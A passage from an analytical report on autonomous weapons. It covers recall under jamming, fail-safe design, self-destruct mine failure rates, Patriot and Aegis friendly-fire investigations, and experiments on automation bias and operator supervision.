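To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, and the Harpy are real. The other two are imaginary drones that carry HARM-like missiles and return to base after a mission. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software, so they could share a fault, such as mistaking a civilian radar for an enemy one.

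| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets one weapon could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The person who launches it | About 4½ minutes | One |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | Over 2½ hours | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A person, who approves each target by radio | Hours | One for each mistaken approval |
| Autonomous drone | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

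A fault in a HARM matters only if a wrong target is in the sensor's narrow view during the short time the sensor is active. A Harpy with the same fault has more than thirty times as long to find a wrong target, and it searches a much wider area. But each Harpy can destroy only one target, and the commander can stop launching them after a mistake.

However, the commander may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. Suppose a unit launches twenty, and the first hits a civilian radar after ten minutes. The other nineteen could keep searching for more than two hours with the same fault. If the unit had fired twenty HARMs together instead, all would have landed before anyone knew about the first mistake. Nobody could have recalled them either, but each would have flown toward a radar that a person had chosen.

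The autonomous drone could do the most damage of the four, because it searches for a long time, carries several missiles, and may be able to roam thousands of miles. Its operators can repair the fault after it returns, but the repair helps only on the next mission.

### When the link is down

A recall order normally travels over the same radio link that jamming cuts. If a drone attacks on its own because its operator can no longer reach it, the operator can't call it off either. Operators may be unable to reach underwater drones even without jamming, because radio travels badly through water.

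Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options. A *fail-safe* weapon attacks only targets that people approved beforehand, and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A *fail-dangerous* weapon follows the same rule for offensive attacks but may use limited lethal force in self-defense. A *fail-deadly* weapon may also attack new targets it finds by itself.

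A weapon is "fail-safe" in this sense if it will not select new targets, whether or not anyone can still stop it. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 would count, since people had selected their targets.

If a weapon is fail-safe, an enemy can jam its link to protect anything its operators have not yet found. If it is fail-deadly, it keeps attacking when the link is jammed, but without a supervisor. The enemy could therefore choose when a supervised autonomous weapon becomes unsupervised.

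An enemy can also attack the stop channel. Forging the stop order could disarm a whole fleet, and forging other orders could redirect it. Defense One argues that autonomy makes redirection easier. A hacker would have to reproduce the pilot's controls to use a stolen remotely piloted aircraft, but would only have to change the general instructions of an autonomous one.

A military could avoid this risk by cutting the link. Scharre considers this a strange choice, because malware can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and operators would then have no way to regain control. Without the link, a hack would be somewhat less likely but could do far more harm.

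Scharre also thinks the dilemma is less absolute than it looks, because jamming rarely blocks all communication. Capable militaries have jam-resistant links, though these carry less data and have a shorter range. The crew of a nearby aircraft could use one to approve targets for a drone, since a request with a picture of the target needs little data. Scharre made this argument in 2016, before the heavy jamming of the war in Ukraine, so it needs checking against more recent experience.

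A stop order can be a single short coded message, so it needs less data than a picture. A link too weak to send pictures back may still carry the order, but without pictures the operator will not know when to give it.

Engineers could also design the weapon to attack only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. Jamming would then stop the attack instead of blocking the order to stop it. But this would also give the enemy an easy way to disable the weapon, so a military that bought autonomy to overcome jamming would gain very little.

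### Limits that need no link

Users can set limits before launch that apply even when no one is in contact with the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues list restrictions on the type of target, the area and duration of the search, and the number and power of the munitions. They also describe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set place if it leaves its permitted area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions.

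These limits cap the parts of damage potential, and they take effect even if nobody notices an error. If a timer ended the ten faulty drones' attacks after 90 seconds, the drones could make at most 30 wrong attacks. If each drone carried only two munitions, they could make at most 20.

A small supply of ammunition is the most dependable limit because no software has to enforce it. A geographic boundary is less dependable because the weapon has to determine its position. Many drones navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake, so an attack that cuts the radio link may also disable the boundary.

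How well a limit on target type works depends on how well the target description separates military objects from civilian ones. Very few civilian objects fit the description of an incoming rocket, but many fit that of a truck. Boulanin and colleagues add that an object can quickly gain or lose legal protection when people use it differently, even if its shape and heat stay the same. Users can also load a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, but it will not include a clinic that opened after the list was made.

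C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases, combines an automatic limit on where it can fire with a human check. According to Scharre, the system draws a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft nearby and tracks those aircraft more precisely than people could. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round before the gun fires.

Mechanisms that shut a weapon down when it malfunctions catch only the faults that the weapon's own checks can detect. A dead sensor is easy to detect, but if the targeting software misidentifies an ambulance as a missile launcher with high confidence, every component is working normally and nothing triggers the shutdown.

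Every limit also makes the weapon less useful to its owner. A twenty-minute search finds fewer targets than a two-hour one, so commanders who badly need results will be tempted to choose the longer search.

### The record of self-deactivating mines

Militaries have long experience with one such limit, the self-destruct timer. Some American mines contain one, and it has to work unaided because nobody can supervise or recall a mine. *Military Operations* (2002), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how these mines performed in the 1991 Gulf War.

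American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines, mostly from aircraft. Before use, they set each mine to destroy itself after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer failed, the battery would run down within 120 days and disable the mine. The Pentagon put the reliability of the self-destruct mechanism at 99.99 percent and that of the battery backup at more than 99.999 percent.

At the first of those rates, about 12 mines should have failed to destroy themselves, but a contractor that cleared one of the seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

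The Pentagon disputed the contractor's data. The contractor had listed 746 antitank mines of one artillery-fired type, but American forces said they had fired only 432, and GAO could not explain the difference. The Pentagon also said GAO had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance and so exaggerated the failure rate, but the contractor counted unexploded cluster bomblets separately. Without the 746 disputed mines, the count is still 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the expected number. A Pentagon program manager who visited the clearance work had also judged the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

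According to a 1998 Army field manual, 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, a much higher rate than the Pentagon gave. That would be about 2,400 to 5,900 of the mines used in the war, which makes the contractor's count easy to believe.

Over 14 years, the Pentagon tested almost 67,000 of these mines at a proving ground, and none remained live afterward. By the 3/*n* rule, that record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, or no more than about five failures among the mines used in the Gulf. The most likely explanation for the gap is that conditions in Kuwait differed from those at the proving ground. Army manuals warn that sand, slopes, vegetation, snow and hard surfaces all make the mines less reliable. Pentagon experts also suggested that troops had misused some mines, or had scattered many thousands more than were recorded.

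With a 5 percent failure rate, 95 percent of the mines still destroy themselves on schedule, whereas older mines can stay active for years. A mine that fails to destroy itself may stop working as a weapon when its battery dies. This backup has an advantage over the timer because a battery runs down without any mechanism having to act, but it leaves the explosive in place. Former employees of the contractor told GAO that more than a year after the war, they had seen what they believed were American mines explode for no apparent reason, perhaps because of the desert heat.

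A timer also doesn't protect people who enter the area before it expires. The Air Force flew more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines, the most common type, without reporting or recording them, and American ground units then drove through minefields they did not know about. A former Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch in the 1990s that many officers "would never employ scatterables in their area of operations", even self-destructing ones, because they would not risk their soldiers' lives on the technology.

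The United States appears to have used Gator mines again in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts identified American antitank mines in photographs from a residential area near Shiraz in southern Iran. The United States is the only party to the war known to have these mines. US Central Command declined to comment to CBS News. Iran's Tasnim news agency said several people had died, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers*. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon whether, when and where it had used them. Nobody has published a count of how many self-destructed on time, so the Gulf War figures remain the better evidence.

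A drone whose timer fails can search only until its fuel runs out, which takes hours, while a mine's battery can last months. But the drone can do more harm in that time because it moves and may carry several munitions. If drone timers failed at the rate the Army manual gives for mines, 20 to 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 would keep attacking after their timers should have stopped them.

### Shells cannot be recalled either

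A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that armies have never been able to recall an artillery shell and cannot recall most missiles after launch. If commanders may use those weapons, it seems odd to object that nobody can stop a Harpy.

According to the ICRC, a person who fires a shell or an ordinary missile chooses the specific target, time and place, even if the weapon takes a while to arrive, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not. Being unable to stop a weapon matters less when the user has already made those choices.

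An artillery commander needs to know who is near the target for the minute or two that a shell is in the air. If the danger zone extends 100 meters from the target, it covers about 0.03 square kilometers. A commander who sends a Harpy over forty square kilometers has to consider an area more than 1,200 times as large, for over two and a half hours. People and radars can move a long way in that time.

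The comparison is fairer for some weapons than for others. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more, and a family could arrive at the target in that time, so its user also relies on information that may be out of date, but knows which place to keep watching. An autonomous weapon that searches a small patch of open sea for five minutes gives its user little more to worry about than a HARM does. The objection therefore succeeds for autonomous weapons with tight limits on time and area, and gets weaker as the search grows longer and wider.

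It also fails for weapons that can attack repeatedly. An artillery crew that sees its first shell land on the wrong village can stop firing, because each shell needs a new decision to fire. An autonomous drone with six missiles needs no further decision after launch, and if its link is down, nobody who sees the first attack can stop the other five.

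## What accident investigations show

The Patriot is an American air-defense system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each shot. In its automatic mode, the computer fires unless a person stops it, which makes the Patriot a supervised autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Britain and the United States investigated both cases in unusual detail.

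Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Safeguard was a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there are almost no friendly aircraft. The Patriot operates in lower and far more crowded air, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too quickly for people to handle each step, and the Army came out of the war confident in it.

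### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (24 March in some accounts, including Scharre's), a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Allied aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded radio signal from the ground. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission.

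The Patriot battery that detected the Tornado was short of equipment too. Its communications set had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery contacted headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic. It also had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The British report describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means largely on its own, not that the computer decided to fire.

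As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. That description was very broad because it covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew on the ground saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, sent the coded signal and got no answer. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

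The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, but Hawley (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

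US Central Command attributed the misidentification to faulty equipment on the aircraft and found that the crew that shot it down had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among eight contributing factors because they were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

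### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready".

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Scharre adds that the Army may have caused it by arranging its radars in a non-standard way. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The officer had meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in that mode.

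Each Patriot interceptor carries its own radar and adjusts its course in flight, as MIT Technology Review explained in 2005. Hawley believes this one looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. According to Scharre, Army investigators never established why the interceptor turned toward the jet.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and probably never knew they were shooting at an aircraft. The official investigation put more weight on human error. It attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a December 2004 Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

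The standby procedure was a safeguard, but it contributed to the accident by giving an ordinary order a second meaning. UNIDIR warned about this kind of interaction when it said that added protections can make a system harder to understand.

### Two error rates

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared those mistakes with the scale of the operation, in which about 60 Patriot batteries were in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

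Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. One is the risk to a pilot on each flight, which was small. The 18 percent figure is the better guide for a Patriot operator judging how likely an alarm is to be false.

The rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so about four alarms in five would have been false. On a test range with equal numbers of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles, nearly all of the same computer's alarms would be correct.

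A small risk per flight can also be large compared with the other dangers of a war. The Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the invasion.

The batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles hurt anyone. The Board called this a substantial success, but said the largely automatic way of operating was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

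### What people knew beforehand

Nobody predicted the exact chain of events that killed White, but many people knew that Patriots might shoot at friendly aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns. Scharre notes that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The Defense Science Board found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. There had been signs even in the 1991 war. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* quotes a soldier who spent two hours in a hot chemical suit because a radar had mistaken returning American B-52 bombers for Scuds.

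In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. Twelve years later, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is more modest, saying that specialists are very good at predicting what kinds of error an automated system and its crew will make, but very weak at predicting when and how often.

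How predictable the system was in operation therefore depended on who was making the prediction. The army's specialists knew that the computer could confuse aircraft with missiles, because it had done so in several tests before the war. The crews were surprised by this fault; Hawley found that the specialists' knowledge had not reached crew training or procedures.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames accidents on the way militaries buy software. If developers hear from operators only in the final tests, it is too late to change the design, and the operators are left with confusing displays and hidden faults. One of Ding's examples is a Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud missile in 1991. The Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO traced the failure to a small timing error that grew for as long as the battery's computer ran. The designers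 had not expected crews to run it for long periods, but it had been on for more than 100 hours.

The Army changed its software and training after 2003, and Scharre wrote in 2016 that it had corrected the problems. But Hawley watched a test of the upgraded system in 2006 and found that mistaken shootdowns were still too frequent. In 2017 he wrote that they still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

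### How the shooting stopped

The interceptors that hit the Tornado and the F/A-18 could both have been aborted in flight, but their crews failed at the first of the five steps needed to stop a weapon because they did not know that anything was wrong.

Patriot crews did prevent further shots. They work in a van near their launchers, so they could take the system out of action without relying on a long radio link. Scharre argues that this kept single errors from turning into mass killing of friendly forces. He thinks the conditions behind the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred, and that an unsupervised Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft.

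Removing the underlying danger took longer. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar. The standby procedure then failed to protect White, who died ten days after the Tornado's loss. The Air Force only then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Iraq fired no more of them at targets the Patriots had to defend, so the coalition suffered no losses from the restriction.

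### USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine's data are right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a computerized system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles, but the captain decided to fire.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared Aegis's recordings with the crew's memories. Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

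The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. He had more time than the Patriot crew had with the Tornado, but it did not help, because his crew grew more certain of their mistaken belief. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly cite this case, since a computer with a rule against firing at climbing aircraft that send civilian codes would have spared the airliner. The Tornado case shows the weakness of that argument, because there the computer misidentified the aircraft and the crew failed to question it.

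Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea in December 2024. Its crew had been defending an aircraft carrier against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, and mistook jets returning to the carrier for cruise missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's data link and identification equipment had been failing for weeks and that people aboard believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Both aviators survived by ejecting just before the missile struck.

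Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18 about a minute later, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. By then someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report. A weapon that fired once a minute without waiting for approval could have launched about five missiles in that time.

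Faulty software contributed to the shootdown. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy found a fault affecting identification on many ships, not only Gettysburg or other cruisers, and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the accident. The fault led to a shootdown only on Gettysburg, which had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. A radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The investigators still held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken together, did not justify firing.

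### Automatic guns

Unlike Aegis on those two ships, the Phalanx has fired at the wrong thing without anyone choosing the target. In February 1991, Iraq launched missiles toward American and British warships in the Gulf. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri, according to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium, the metal in the gun's ammunition. Nobody was hurt.

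The engineers could have foreseen this, since chaff is designed to look like a target to radar. But the accident required two ships in a particular position to use their defenses at the same moment. Nobody could realistically have intervened, because a Phalanx fires dozens of rounds a second and the burst was over almost at once.

In an earlier, deadlier accident, during a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on USS El Paso shot down a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The falling drone still met the gun's criteria for a threat, and those criteria didn't include what was behind the drone.

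Writers on autonomous weapons often cite an accident in South Africa too, but it is weaker evidence. In October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun at the army's Lohatlha training ground swung out of its firing sector and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a computer fault and described the gun spraying hundreds of shells while an officer tried to stop it. Later accounts describe a single burst of about twenty shells, which that gun would fire in roughly a second. The military's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a small pin that had sheared, though others have disputed its explanation. If the board was right, the gun selected no target, and the accident shows more about the danger of standing near powered weapons than about autonomy. Whether or not the board was right, a person could have prevented the deaths only by keeping the soldiers out of the gun's reach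 beforehand.

### Decades of ordinary use

These accidents are few considering how long such weapons have been in service. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the United States and other countries have fielded the Phalanx, Aegis, the Patriot and loitering munitions like the Harpy for decades. Homing torpedoes have been in use even longer. No publicly known accident with any of these weapons has killed friendly forces or civilians on the scale that Scharre fears.

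That is evidence against the idea that a weapon which picks its own targets must soon go out of control. But it is hard to calculate a failure rate from it, because militaries don't publish how many hours these weapons spend in automatic mode or how many objects they encounter in that mode. A Phalanx may spend twenty years at sea but very little of that time in automatic mode. Phalanxes are so rarely used against real missiles that it made international news when USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile with one in January 2024. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record is more reassuring when the number of encounters, *n*, is larger, but nobody outside the militaries knows *n* for these weapons.

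The record also depends on where people use these weapons. In December 1988, an American jet launched a Harpoon, a missile that homes in on ships by radar, during an exercise near Hawaii. An Indian merchant ship, the Jagvivek, had missed a warning to stay clear and strayed into the test area. The missile, which carried no explosive, homed in on the Jagvivek instead of the target and killed a crew member. The Harpoon's seeker had found a ship, as its designers intended, but the people using it wrongly believed that the target was the only ship there. That kind of belief is usually correct at sea but rarely would be near a town.

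### High-reliability organizations

The people who operate these weapons may also partly explain the good record, as high reliability theory would suggest. Hawley draws on Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two of the best-known writers on the theory, who say the safest organizations have a quality they call mindfulness. People in these organizations stay wary when everything is going well, and they look into small irregularities before these can grow into accidents.

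Hawley thinks a highly automated weapon needs an organization whose members accept that the system can be wrong, learn from experience when to trust it, and train on difficult cases instead of drills. He says Patriot units have never met this standard. The Army shortened training after 1991 and gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers, and it still moves people to other jobs before they become truly proficient. An Army general described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

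The Gettysburg case shows that high reliability in one part of a naval group may not extend to the rest. The cruiser was protecting an aircraft carrier, whose flight deck is a textbook example of a high-reliability organization. But Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group for only seven of the 45 days before the accident, so the teams that had to tell friendly jets from missiles had little practice together.

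Americans for Responsible Innovation puts more of the responsibility on design. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service, so governments should examine them before signing a contract. Hawley's account supports both views. Better training would have helped the Patriot crews, but the automatic mode also gave them few chances to influence what the computer did. Mindfulness is even harder to achieve with a weapon that travels away from its operators, or one that an army issues by the thousand to soldiers with a few weeks of training.

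### The limits of accident cases

Investigators study cases in which something went badly wrong, so their cases cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. It is also hard to tell from these cases alone which conditions caused an accident. The Patriot crews were poorly trained and their identification equipment was unreliable, but both were also true on the many days when they shot down no friendly aircraft. Studying near misses would help, but often nobody investigates them. Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of close calls with the Patriot's automatic mode in 1991.

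Much of the evidence is also secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its Gettysburg report. The most recent case is an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command has so far attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet* (2026).

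Almost all the well-documented cases involve older systems that follow written rules and have a crew close by. Software that has learned from thousands of radar tracks might have recognized the Tornado as an aircraft when the Patriot, using broad criteria, did not. But if it had made the same mistake, the investigation would have been harder, because a learned classifier has no list of criteria to read. The British board could read the Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad, and recommend tighter ones.

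## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Experimenters can change one thing at a time, such as the crew's training or the display, and measure whether people catch more of a machine's mistakes. Accident investigators cannot make this comparison because they cannot rerun a shootdown.

People supervising a machine can trust it too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon might let a wrong attack go ahead because of automation bias, or halt a correct one because of algorithm aversion. People watching for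 rare events also get worse at noticing them over time, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

### Soldiers and cadets with AI advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports the largest recent experiment on soldiers. It tested how a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting affected the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Many legal scholars had assumed that soldiers would approve whatever such a system recommended. The abstract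 of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

This result compares two sources of advice, so it does not show how many wrong targets the participants would have caught. An officer who approved 80 percent of recommendations from humans and 70 percent of those from an AI would count as averse to algorithms, but could still approve most of the AI's wrong targets.

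Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured responses to wrong advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. The cadet could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

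In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9.0 percent. These figures understate the problem because the AI was right in about half of those trials and could not have misled anyone in them. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates in trials where the AI was wrong were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

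Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is probably too high, because it treats anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. It seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The comparison covers 516 cadet trials, close to the total expected if those cadets were counted. The 236 cadets each did five easier trials, with AI advice in four of every nine, which would produce about 524.

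The cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at the task. They correctly identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. The cadets still resisted bad advice more often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took the test, so the experiment cannot show that military training made the difference. Cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as "still undergoing testing", but the description hardly affected the public.

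*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment on 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance that people would change their answer after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a brief introduction to an AI system could make them rely on it more than no introduction would. But these differences are small, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since half of the advice was correct.

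*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment that studied the decision to fire more directly. Officer cadets played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting soldiers on reconnaissance. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips carried labels like those of an AI system, and some of the labels were wrong.

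The labels had no significant effect. In clear footage, the 54 participants decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. The researchers then blurred the footage for another 27 cadets, expecting them to need the labels more. These cadets made more mistakes, but the labels still had no significant effect. Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first error.

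The cadets ignored the labels but still judged some cases badly. According to the study's statistical model for the clear footage, the chance of a correct decision was about 94 percent when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 percent when the stranger held an oddly shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. The cadets would therefore have shot about two-thirds of these camera carriers, even with a correct label. They also remained confident in their wrong decisions. With so few participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

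### Machines that are usually right

Participants in the aircraft and Australian experiments had good reason to be wary because the machine was often wrong. No army would knowingly field a targeting system that was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies.

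In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a flight simulation handled two tasks by hand while an automated system managed the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines caught failures easily.

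In a 1999 flight simulation, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured errors of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 percent of important events. Students with an aid responded to 59 percent of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. They followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted the aid.

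The same habit appeared in a simulation of armed drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment by R. D. Dunlap in which operators could accept or reject each plan the drones proposed. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators began accepting them automatically, and the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

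People find it hard to keep checking a system's proposals when errors are rare. If a system proposes 50 targets a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, its operator will see an error about once every 20 days. By then the operator will have approved nearly 1,000 good targets and learned that checking them makes no difference.

Attention can also fade within a single watch. During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, and the rate changed little over the rest of the two-hour session. The supervisor of a loitering munition might have to watch for more than two hours for an error that occurs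 much less often than the double jumps did.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Cummings and colleagues compared simulator studies of people controlling several unmanned vehicles. Operators managed more vehicles when computers did more of the flying and navigation.

| Vehicles | What the operator still did | Most vehicles one person managed |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Approved or vetoed the computer's plans | 4 |
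| Drones attacking air defenses | Chose actions with the computer's suggestions | 5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Set overall goals | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Redirected missiles to new targets | 12 |

These numbers are rough, because most of the researchers relied on expert observers to judge whether an operator was coping. They also describe normal missions. An operator who can attend to five drones in turn may be unable to stop all five if a shared fault makes them all malfunction at once.

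Twelve missiles per operator may be too few for the strikes militaries envision. Cummings and Guerlain report in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that the US Navy foresaw launching up to 128 redirectable Tomahawks in one strike, which would need eleven operators at that ratio.

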